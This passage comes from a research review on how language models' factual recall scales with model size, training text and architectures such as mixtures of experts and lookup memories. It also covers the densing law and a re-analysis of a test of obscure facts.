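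The training mix therefore explains only part of the original gap. When the share of relevant text was the same for both skills, the best model size for factual questions was still larger than for code, and it rose faster as that share increased. The best sizes for the two skills matched only when the mix contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge-rich text, or 2.7 times on the datasets held back for checking.

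Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts need more parameters than code because they are harder to compress. Some of their code results fit this idea. Tests covering many programming languages, including less common ones, seemed to favour larger models than tests of Python alone. They noticed this pattern after seeing the results and could not check it properly on the remaining datasets.

However, comparing equal shares of knowledge-rich text and code is not quite fair. The researchers labelled whole sources, and a code file is nearly all code, whereas most words in a knowledge-rich document do not answer any quiz question. Facts also appear outside the knowledge-rich category. The factual results were also noisier than the code results, and the MMLU questions held back for checking did not follow the pattern, which the researchers attribute to averaging over many subjects.

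Running the control at every budget would have taken well over 1,000 more models, so nobody knows whether the remaining gap between facts and code persists at larger budgets. The control also doesn't settle whether the best model size for facts is larger than the best size for general loss, which matters more to a developer who plans training around loss.

### Which loss to compare with

General loss depends on the validation set, which is the text used to measure it. Roberts and colleagues compared a collection of web pages (FineWeb), its educational subset (FineWeb-Edu) and a collection of code (The Stack). As they changed the balance of code and knowledge in training, the loss on both web collections followed the loss on factual questions, while the loss on The Stack followed the loss on code tests. The best model size at the same compute was also larger when measured on either web collection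 than on The Stack.

At the smallest compute budget, the choice of validation set changed the best model size by over 30% with the usual training mix, and by almost 50% with some other mixes. At the three largest budgets, the difference was still over 10%.

Whether the best model size for factual questions is larger than the best size for general loss depends partly on how much code the validation set contains. A developer who measures loss on ordinary web text may already choose a size close to the best one for factual questions. That would help explain why Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had similar TriviaQA scores.

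Errors of this size also raise average loss only slightly. According to the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a model 10% larger than the best size wastes about 0.3% of its compute, a model 30% larger about 2%, and a model 50% larger about 6%. Recall could be more sensitive to model size. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the curves might look less flat if they showed accuracy instead of loss, but they did not test this.

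### Limits of the experiment

SQuAD and MMLU are imperfect tests of recall. Crowdworkers wrote each SQuAD question about a particular Wikipedia passage, and Roberts and colleagues removed the passages, which can make a question hard to interpret. They also removed MMLU subjects that mainly tested reasoning, but kept college physics and electrical engineering, where some questions need calculation. These flaws do not undermine the main result, because TriviaQA and Natural Questions also favoured larger models. But the questions in all four datasets mostly cover well-known facts, so the experiment gives little evidence about the best split for rare ones.

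The researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. Code has strict syntax and repeats the same patterns, and writing it requires remembering the names of functions and libraries. The results may not apply to mathematics or arguments in ordinary language.

It is also unclear whether the differences, which shrank as budgets grew, would level off or disappear at larger scales. The largest budget was about 1/240 of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. That model has roughly a tenth of the parameters that would minimise loss for its compute, so if the best size for facts is 10% or even 50% above the best size for loss, overtraining moves developers much further from it than their choice of validation set does.

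### Later evidence

Later work supports the result for code better than the result for facts. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code alone, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. They then tested their scaling law with three larger runs that each used about 5 × 10²¹ operations:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on code |
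|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The model with 150 tokens per parameter did best, as the law predicted. A parabola through the three losses has its minimum near 80, so the best ratio may be lower than 150, but it is almost certainly well above 20. Luo and colleagues suggest that code is so repetitive that a model needs a great deal of it to learn anything new.

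Luo and colleagues also found that the gap between code and ordinary language widens with compute, whereas the differences in Roberts and colleagues' experiment shrank. The two results are hard to compare because Luo and colleagues compared scaling laws from separate experiments on code and on ordinary language, while Roberts and colleagues tested both skills in the same models. Luo and colleagues did not test factual recall.

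Two other analyses used published test scores of existing models. *Sloth* (2024) and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) both assume that a model's level in each skill follows

skill = a + b₀ log N + b₁ log D + b₂ (log N)(log D)

where a depends on the model family. They then calculate which N and D give the highest level for a fixed amount of compute. These are their results for about 10²¹ operations:

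| Analysis | Skill | Best parameters | Best training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sloth* | "Knowledge": school science and common sense | 0.16 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| *Sloth* | "Reasoning": mathematics, logic and MMLU | 0.93 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| *A Latent Variable Framework* | Mathematics | 0.07 billion | 2.39 trillion |
| *A Latent Variable Framework* | Common sense (HellaSwag) | 1.12 billion | 0.15 trillion |
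| *A Latent Variable Framework* | Logic and language puzzles | 1.12 billion | 0.15 trillion |

The 2025 paper presents its results as agreeing with Roberts and colleagues, while *Sloth* seems to show the opposite, with knowledge benefiting more from tokens and reasoning more from parameters. Neither paper is good evidence about facts, because none of these skills is based on closed-book factual questions. The two papers also disagree about HellaSwag, which *Sloth* counts as part of its "knowledge" skill.

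The formula is also poorly suited to finding the best split. At fixed compute, log N and log D sum to a constant, so without the last term the skill level is a straight line in log N and the calculated optimum is always at an extreme. All five results in the table use either the smallest model or the least text that the researchers allowed. The result for mathematics is about 34,000 tokens per parameter.

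### A toy example

A natural explanation for Roberts and colleagues' result is that facts fill up a model's parameters. A rough calculation shows why this cannot be right if a model simply needs a fixed number of exposures to learn a fact. Suppose N × D = 10²¹, which takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, twice their largest budget. With 20 tokens per parameter,

20N² = 10²¹

N ≈ 7.1 billion parameters

D ≈ 141 billion tokens

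If each fact takes 50 bits and the model can store 2 bits per parameter, it has room for

2 × 7.1 × 10⁹ / 50 ≈ 280 million facts

Now suppose that the text states one fact every 100 tokens, or 1.41 billion statements in all, and that the k-th most common fact appears in proportion to k^−1.23. Adding up k^−1.23 over all facts gives about 4.94, so the k-th fact appears

(1.41 × 10⁹ / 4.94) × k^−1.23 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁸ × k^−1.23 times

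Suppose also that a model needs 100 exposures to learn a fact, which is roughly in line with the results of Lu and Zhang and *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. The number of appearances falls to 100 at about k = 180,000. The model therefore has room for 280 million facts but sees only about 180,000 often enough to learn them.

The assumptions are rough, but the gap is so large that changing them barely affects the conclusion. If 10 exposures were enough, the model could learn about 1.2 million facts. Even if every fact appeared equally often, 1.41 billion statements could provide 100 exposures to at most 14 million facts, a twentieth of what the model could store. At Roberts and colleagues' smallest budget, a model with 20 tokens per parameter would have room for 9 million facts, but only about 11,000 would appear often enough in its training data to be learned.

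With a fixed threshold of 100 exposures, a larger model would in fact learn fewer facts at the same compute, because it would train on less text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Facts that fit | Facts seen at least 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 71 billion | 5 | 570 million | 100,000 |
| 7.1 billion | 141 billion | 20 | 280 million | 180,000 |
| 3.5 billion | 283 billion | 80 | 140 million | 310,000 |
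| 120 million | 8.3 trillion | 68,000 | 4.8 million | 4.8 million |

The best model for facts would have only 120 million parameters, the size at which the two limits meet. Roberts and colleagues found that larger models are better for facts, so either a model needs fewer exposures as it grows, or something other than facts uses most of its capacity.

### Do larger models need fewer exposures?

Doubling a model's size at fixed compute halves its training text, and so halves the exposures to every fact. For the larger model to learn more facts, it must need fewer than half as many exposures. In general, if the number of exposures needed falls as N^−q, the number of facts learned at fixed compute changes as

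N^((q − 1)/1.23)

so larger models come out ahead only if q is greater than 1.

Larger models seem to learn more from each exposure. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained five models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to find web pages by generating a short identifier for each page. With the number of exposures to each training example held fixed, larger models learned more. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on 32 million pages was about as accurate as one with 1.7 billion trained on 8 million. These results don't show how many fewer exposures a larger model needs to learn the same amount, and learning page identifiers may differ from learning facts in ordinary text.

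The study of scholarly references by Smith and colleagues gives conflicting estimates of q. In their formula, a model ten times larger can do equally well on a topic with 1,600 times fewer works, which would put q at about 3.2. But the median citation count of correctly recalled papers was only three times lower for Llama 3.1 405B than for the 8B version, which would put q at about 0.3. Neither the number of works nor the number of citations directly measures exposures, so it remains unclear whether q is greater than 1.

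### Does other text compete for storage?

In the toy example, all of a model's capacity goes to facts, but in the theory of Gu and colleagues, facts compete for that capacity with everything else in the text. Whether a model learns a fact then depends on how frequent the fact is in the text, not on the total number of times it appears during training.

This makes it much easier to explain why larger models do better. Training on less text reduces the number of exposures to a fact but not its frequency, and Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as N^−1.15. With the frequencies in the toy example, the number of facts common enough to learn would grow as N^(1.15/1.23), or N^0.93. Doubling the model's size would nearly double the number of facts it learns, as long as it still saw each fact enough times.

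Small models do fail to learn facts they have seen many times. Gu and colleagues also found this in a 410-million-parameter model after about 200 exposures to each biography. They then measured how many steps a 70-million-parameter model needed to recall 40% of the facts. When they lowered the share of biographies in the text to 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to higher shares. If the model needed a fixed number of exposures to learn each fact, the number of steps would not rise so steeply.

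Competition for storage could also explain why the gap in Roberts and colleagues' results was largest at small budgets. Small models gain so much from learning general patterns that they may not store even fairly well-known facts. Larger models can store more of the facts tested in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so extra size helps less. But the gap could also shrink because larger models have fewer easy questions left to get right, whatever limits their recall.

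Roberts and colleagues' control is harder to explain by competition alone. When they increased the share of knowledge-rich text, the best model size for factual questions rose. In Gu and colleagues' theory, more frequent facts become worth storing in smaller models, which gives no obvious reason for the best size to rise. A limit on exposures explains it better, because when each fact appears more often per token, a model needs fewer tokens to learn it, leaving more compute for a larger model. Gu and colleagues' theory also assumes long training. To find how recall changes with model size, they trained on about four times the compute-optimal number of tokens for the 410-million-parameter model, whereas the best models in Roberts and colleagues' control were trained on at most 16 tokens per parameter.

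Competition for storage and the need for exposures probably both matter. Competition explains why small models miss even common facts, and the need for exposures limits how much text a developer can give up for a larger model. To separate the two effects, researchers could insert facts at known frequencies and divide the same compute differently between parameters and tokens. Roberts and colleagues did not control how often each fact appeared, and Gu and colleagues did not hold compute fixed as they changed model size. If competition is the main limit, training a model of a given size for longer should barely change how rare a fact it can learn. If exposures are the main limit, doubling the length of training should let the model learn facts that are half as frequent.

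## Whether storage can grow without more computation

In a dense model, every parameter helps to process every token, so a larger model has more room for facts and does more computation. Roberts and colleagues found that larger dense models answer factual questions better, but either the extra room or the extra computation could be the reason. Other designs can separate the two, because mixtures of experts and lookup memories add parameters that most tokens do not use, while looped models add computation without adding parameters. If storage limits recall, adding parameters should improve it even when most tokens do not use them, and adding loops should not improve it.

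The evidence on looping fits this. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, looping greatly improved performance on nested arithmetic but left storage at about 2 bits per parameter. *CHASE* (2026) reports a similar gain in arithmetic for Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Running the same four layers six times raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 7.5% to 99.35%.

### Total and active parameters

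Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, used theory and experiments to study what extra experts can and cannot do. Suppose a one-layer model has to memorise arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random sequences, in which each token is a list of m numbers. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, so a dense model needs on the order of n parameters and uses all of them every time. A mixture of experts also needs about n parameters in total. But a router can divide the sequences among K experts, so that each sequence uses only about

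n/K + K × m

parameters, where the last term is the cost of the router. This is smallest when K = √(n/m). With a million sequences and m = 100, the best number of experts is 100, and each sequence uses about 20,000 parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Extra experts do not help with every problem. Jelassi and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether two points in a network share a neighbour. The attention part of the layer has to gather the relevant links and pass them to the experts as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. If the width is too small, the list leaves out information the experts need, and adding more experts cannot recover it. Their proof covers only one-layer models, so it does not show how large the effect is in real ones.

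Experiments with small 12-layer models showed the same contrast. The researchers trained them to memorise phone books with up to 3 million entries, and the largest book a model could learn depended on its total parameters. One model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. Accuracy in finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points depended mainly on active parameters.

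Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens. On five tests of world knowledge, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, mixtures of experts roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters, although they used far fewer parameters for each token. The mixtures of experts did worse than these dense models on common-sense and mathematics tests.

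### The best number of experts

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied the same contrast with many more designs in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2026. The models had 16 layers, a width of 512, 1,024 or 2,048, and 8 to 256 experts per layer. Each token used 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the experts in each layer. These dimensions give the experts about 0.2 billion parameters in the smallest model and more than 50 billion in the largest. Every model trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

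Adding experts without changing the number active for each token kept lowering the training loss and raising scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. But scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell. They peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. At the same training loss, models that used more experts for each token did better at mathematics. A separate set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same pattern on programming tests.

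Nakamura and colleagues suggest that dividing a fixed amount of text among more experts leaves each expert with too little to learn how to reason. They summarise their results by saying that memorisation improves with fewer tokens per parameter. That wording is misleading, because their main experiment lowered the ratio only by adding parameters and kept the number of tokens fixed. The result therefore does not show that a developer should use less text in order to add parameters. Roberts and colleagues did reduce the text as they added parameters, in dense models.

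One extra run shows that recall also depends on the number of training tokens. The researchers trained a model with 16 experts per layer on 1 trillion tokens instead of 125 billion. Its TriviaQA score rose from 27.9% to 53.5%, while its GSM8K score rose only from 31.8% to 36.3%. The gain in mathematics was small partly because mathematics made up about 7% of the longer run's text. The amount of Wikipedia text only roughly doubled, so much of the gain in recall probably came from facts repeated elsewhere on the web.

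#### Further training and more attempts

Nakamura and colleagues tried two ways to improve the mathematics scores of models with too many experts. One was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to GSM8K training problems, and the other was sampling 128 answers to each problem and taking the most common. Both methods raised scores across the range of models, but models with too many experts still scored lower than those near the best ratio.

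The paper's abstract states this conclusion more firmly than its appendix supports. As the number of answers increased, the decline gradually eased in models with eight active experts but grew steeper in models with two. When the researchers removed GSM8K problems and synthetic versions of them from the original training text, the pattern after reinforcement learning changed somewhat, and they did not explain why. They also acknowledge that the best number of experts for reasoning might be higher with more training text.

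### Recall at equal loss

Mixtures of experts also test whether recall follows loss. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models at fixed compute budgets while varying the share of experts left unused for each token, from none to 98%. As this share rose, the loss fell steadily, and the compute-optimal model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for more training text.

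At equal loss, the share of unused experts made no visible difference to performance on questions from Wikidata, but models with more unused experts did worse on SQuAD, where they had to find the answer in a passage. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that TriviaQA scores followed training loss almost regardless of how many experts were unused, while mathematics scores did not. Loss predicted recall better than reasoning in these experiments.

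Jelassi and colleagues, by contrast, found that among models with equal loss, mixtures of experts recalled more facts than dense models and reasoned about equally well. The models' training text included the training questions from the tests used to compare them, which may have rewarded memorisation more than ordinary text does. So the other two results are probably a better guide to models trained on the web, but the disagreement is unresolved.

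Abnar and colleagues also report that step-by-step reasoning helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. This does not directly contradict Nakamura and colleagues, who compared mixtures of experts with each other and sampled more answers instead of asking for longer reasoning.

### Memory layers

A lookup memory further separates storage from computation by storing information in a large table and reading only a few entries for each token. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced an efficient version, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta, 2024) developed it further. Each entry has a key and a value, both learned in training. The model turns its internal signal for the current token into a query, finds the entries whose keys match the query best, and averages their values, weighted by how well each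 key matches.

Comparing every query with millions of keys would be slow, so each key combines two halves from separate lists. With 4,096 half-keys in each list, the table has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, entries. The score of a full key is the sum of the scores of its halves, so the model can find the best entries by comparing the query with only 8,192 half-keys.

Berges and colleagues replaced up to three feed-forward layers with memory layers that shared one table. These results are for a 1.3-billion-parameter base model trained on 1 trillion tokens, with Meta's Llama 2 7B for comparison. The TriviaQA scores include partial credit.

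| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| With memory | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| With a larger memory | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B (dense) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

The memory nearly doubled the TriviaQA score with almost no extra computation per token. But the model needed 139 billion parameters to approach the recall of a dense model with 7 billion, which had trained on twice as much text. A parameter in the memory therefore contributed much less to recall than one in a dense model. The mixture of experts did no better on TriviaQA than the small dense model, although it had nearly three times as many parameters. Berges and colleagues tested it with a different routing method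 from the one used in training, which may have lowered its score.

Adding a table of 64 billion parameters to a base model of 8 billion raised the TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 and the MMLU score from 59.7% to 63.0%. One programming score rose by 1.8 points and another fell by 2.0, so the benefit was clearer for knowledge than for code.

### Fetching knowledge by topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) describe a design from Apple that fetches parameters once for a whole question. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Groups at the levels in use have their own blocks of parameters. For each question, the system finds the closest group at each level and adds their blocks to the model's feed-forward layers.

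The experiment with a 410-million-parameter model included two controls. One was an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text, and the other was a model given the same extra block for every question.

| Model | Training tokens | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.1 trillion | 52.3% | 40.9% |
| No memory | 2.2 trillion | 53.2% | 41.1% |
| The same 50 million extra parameters for every question | 2.2 trillion | 55.5% | 41.8% |
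| 50 million parameters fetched for each question | 2.2 trillion | 56.1% | 45.9% |

Neither doubling the training text nor adding a few parameters improved the specific-knowledge score much. Fetching the relevant block from a bank of 12.7 billion parameters raised that score by about 4 points but hardly changed common knowledge. The specific-knowledge score averages TriviaQA and Natural Questions with some common-sense tests, so it probably understates the gain in recall.

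The effect was largest for rare facts. When the researchers asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right without the memory and 83% with it. They attribute this to less forgetting, because a block changes only when the model trains on documents about similar topics. The theory of Gu and colleagues suggests another reason. Facts about rare elements make up a much larger share of the text that trains the relevant block than of the web as a whole, so they compete with less material for storage.

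The extra storage requires relatively little additional compute. Training a 160-million-parameter model with a memory bank took up to 1.7 times as much compute as training the model alone.

### Looking up phrases

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., January 2026) introduced Engram, a lookup memory developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens, such as the end of "Princess of Wales", into positions in a table. The model reads the vectors stored there, multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well they fit the context, and adds the result to its internal signals.

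Because the positions of the table's entries depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the entries in advance from ordinary memory instead of the scarce memory on the AI chip. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed the models by at most 2.8%.

Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of inactive parameters between experts and memory. Total parameters, active parameters and training compute stayed the same. The loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when memory took 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens, all with 3.8 billion active parameters:

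| Test | Dense (4.1 billion in total) | Experts only (26.7 billion) | Experts and memory (26.7 billion) | Larger memory (39.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA | 15.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU | 48.6% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 15.2% | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |

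Replacing some experts with memory helped reasoning more than recall. Scores rose by 5.0 points on BBH, 1.9 on TriviaQA and only 0.2 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. The total number of parameters did not change, and the removed experts could also store facts, so a storage limit is no reason to expect a large gain in recall.

The gain in reasoning seems to come from sparing the early layers some work. An ordinary model uses several early layers to recognise that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person, and Engram can supply much of that in one step. The internal signals at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model with experts only. The memory also raised accuracy from 84.2% to 97.0% on one test of finding several pieces of information in a long text. *FactorEngram* (2026), a later variant, reports its largest gains in finding information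 in long texts.

The table is also some evidence that reasoning depends on more than the number of active parameters. The model with experts has the same number of active parameters as the dense model, but its MATH score is nearly twice as high.

When Cheng and colleagues switched the memory off, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading tests. They conclude that the memory holds most of the model's factual knowledge. But if the model also relies on the memory to recognise names, switching it off may have blocked access to facts stored in the experts, which could explain some of the drop. *EngramEdit* (2026) shows more directly that the memory table can hold facts. After the researchers edited the table to change particular facts, recall of the new versions depended mainly on a small set of entries that the relevant phrases activated.

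### Models trained to hold few facts

The opposite approach is to remove facts from training and see which abilities remain. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues trained models on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184. A name kept its label throughout a document but got a new one in the next, so the model could follow a story without learning facts about anyone in it. The software left numbers and dates unchanged and missed 10% to 13% of names.

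The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size, trained on the same documents with the names left in. They then trained each model further on every test's own training questions. These are results for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens:

| Test | Ordinary text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| Facts without documents (LAMA) | 33.8% | 3.7% |
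| SQuAD without the passage | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD with the passage | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| Multi-step yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 75.0% | 80.7% |

The models trained on anonymised text lost nearly all their factual recall but did better on everything else in the table. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. When they had to answer from retrieved documents, they declined more questions and scored higher. Their training loss was higher than that of the ordinary models, though the two losses were measured on different text.

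Some of these differences come from the test itself. The system anonymises questions as well, so a model asked about PERSON1 could not use a fact about a real person even if it had learned one. Labels may also make answers easier to find in a passage, because each label is a single token that shows whether something is a person or a place. This explains the gains in common sense less well, because names matter less there.

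The results suggest that a small model can learn to read and apply common sense without storing many facts about named people and places. They do not show that facts were using capacity those abilities needed, because the models were trained on only 20 billion tokens, about 12 per parameter, and may have had capacity to spare. Cohen and colleagues did not report results for mathematics or programming.

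*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a less drastic method, which moves facts into an external database during training and teaches the model to look them up. Models trained this way had a lower normalised loss than ordinary ones, which fits the idea that learning facts takes up training effort.

### What N should count

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, a scaling law must replace N with two numbers, the parameters used per token (N_active) and the total (N_total). Training compute is about 6 × N_active × D, while the number of facts the model can store depends mainly on N_total, as Allen-Zhu and Li found for mixtures of experts. A developer can therefore increase storage without a proportional increase in training compute, but holding the extra parameters takes more memory.

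Total parameters are still an imperfect measure, as the memory layers with 139 billion parameters show. One reason is that some parameters train on less text than others. If each token uses 2 of 128 experts, the average expert trains on 1/64 of the tokens, or about 2 billion of the 125 billion that Nakamura and colleagues used. In Apple's design, the average block at the third level trains on 1/4,096 of the text, or about 270 million of 1.1 trillion tokens. Pouransari and colleagues warn that compute-optimal laws for dense models may not apply to such parameters.

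The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore no longer has a single clear meaning. Dividing by active parameters better reflects the computation behind each prediction, while dividing by total parameters better reflects how thinly the text is spread. Neither ratio measures how often a fact reaches the parameters that could store it, which matters for recall. If a router sends every document about an element to the same block, that block gets all the exposures to the element's atomic number, even though it trains on a tiny fraction of the text. A scaling law for facts would need to include how often facts reach those parameters, as well as N_total, N_active and D, and none of these studies fits such a law.

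## Whether knowledge and general capability have diverged in released models

Released models allow a test at a far larger scale than the controlled experiments on recall. Since 2023, small open-weight models have caught up with much larger predecessors on tests of mathematics, programming and general ability, but mostly not on obscure facts. This suggests that recall does not simply follow general capability, although it is weaker evidence about training tokens than it first appears.

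### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure called capability density. They estimated how well a reference family of models would score at any size if each trained on 1 trillion tokens. A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, and

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

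A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

The researchers calculated density for 29 open-weight models, using MMLU and four tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. The version of the study published in 2025 covered 51 models and gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 11 in a year.

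Part of the increase in density may not be real, because developers sometimes train on text that resembles the test questions, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Longer training accounts for another part. The reference models are all trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion gets a higher density even if nothing else has improved. But this effect is small for small models. By the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens should match one with 18 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion, the amount used for LLaMA. That is a 2.3-fold gain, whereas density rose more than thirtyfold. Xiao and colleagues credit both the quality and the amount of training text.

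### Li's test of obscure facts

In April 2026, Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tested whether the densing law holds for facts that a model cannot work out. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. About 40% come from the Wikidata database and ask for facts such as the year a museum opened. Another quarter name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one example of their work. GPT-5 wrote most of the rest.

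Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers. The easiest tier contains questions that a model with 0.5 billion parameters could answer. The fifth contains questions that Kimi K2.5, with 1 trillion parameters, could answer but a model with 235 billion could not. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer those in the sixth, and none of the six could answer those in the seventh. A model's overall score is its average across the tiers.

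In the revised version of the paper, Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Some of this pattern comes from how the questions were sorted into tiers. The models used for sorting are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of size, and each tier has the same number of questions, so the average score should rise steadily with the logarithm of size. But the sorting does not explain why models from 19 developers fall so close to one line.

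For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters explained 41%. This agrees with the smaller experiments, in which recall depended mainly on total parameters.

To look for a trend over time, Li fitted

score = a + b₁ log₁₀ N + b₂ × months

to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to these questions, scores at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

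The data are consistent with a moderate improvement, but they rule out the elevenfold yearly gain of the densing law. The estimated rise of 0.13 points a month is equivalent to making a model 27% larger each year, and the top of the interval is equivalent to making it 84% larger.

### The re-analysis

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention mainly for its estimates of the size of closed models, whose developers do not publish parameter counts. Li estimated each model's size by finding the point on the line that matched its score, which gave 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

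In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that the code did not match the paper. Li's original scoring added a point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, so a weak model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted, but the code raised them to zero.

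The floor raised the scores of small models much more than those of large ones. Without it, the average score of models with under 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models with over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The floor therefore flattened the line relating score to size, so a given lead in score implied a larger lead in size. A model that scored 0.1 higher than another appeared to be 4.8 times larger with the floor and 2.3 times larger without it.

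Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. The expected answer to one, about which country Cape Simpson is in, was "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. About a quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name shared by several well-cited researchers.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4.0 trillion to 1.1 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence see the size of the change as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models, and they do not claim that the new figures are right.

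Li accepted the criticism and conceded that the study was premature and could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

Even that range may be too narrow. Few of the open models used to fit the line have 1 trillion parameters or more. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and 67.4% on the sixth tier. No model scored more than about 28% on the seventh, so GPT-5.5 must have averaged at least 96% on the first five. Its estimated size therefore depends mostly on the two hardest tiers, where open models' scores barely rise with size.

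Three of Li's findings survived the re-analysis:

- Recall rises in proportion to the logarithm of size.
- Total parameters predict it better than active ones, although the gap is partly an artefact of how little active counts vary between models.
- There is no clear trend over time at a fixed size. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero when Benjamin and Lawrence adjusted for developer and model family, excluded the open models used for sorting, and scored with and without the floor.

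Li says the last finding falsifies the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence reply that the law was never meant to cover factual recall, and that Li has shown only that it does not apply to these questions. Their reading is fairer, because a law about average benchmark scores can hold even if one kind of ability does not improve.

### Recall compared with other tests

Li also collected developers' published scores on four well-known benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Li then fitted the same kind of formula to each benchmark's scores.

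| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Monthly change at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

Among models of a given size, scores rose about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and almost not at all on the two tests of recall. This is the most direct evidence that knowledge and general capability have diverged. The way Li sorted questions cannot explain the SimpleQA result, because other researchers wrote that test. But the comparison covers only ten models, and developers choose which scores to publish.

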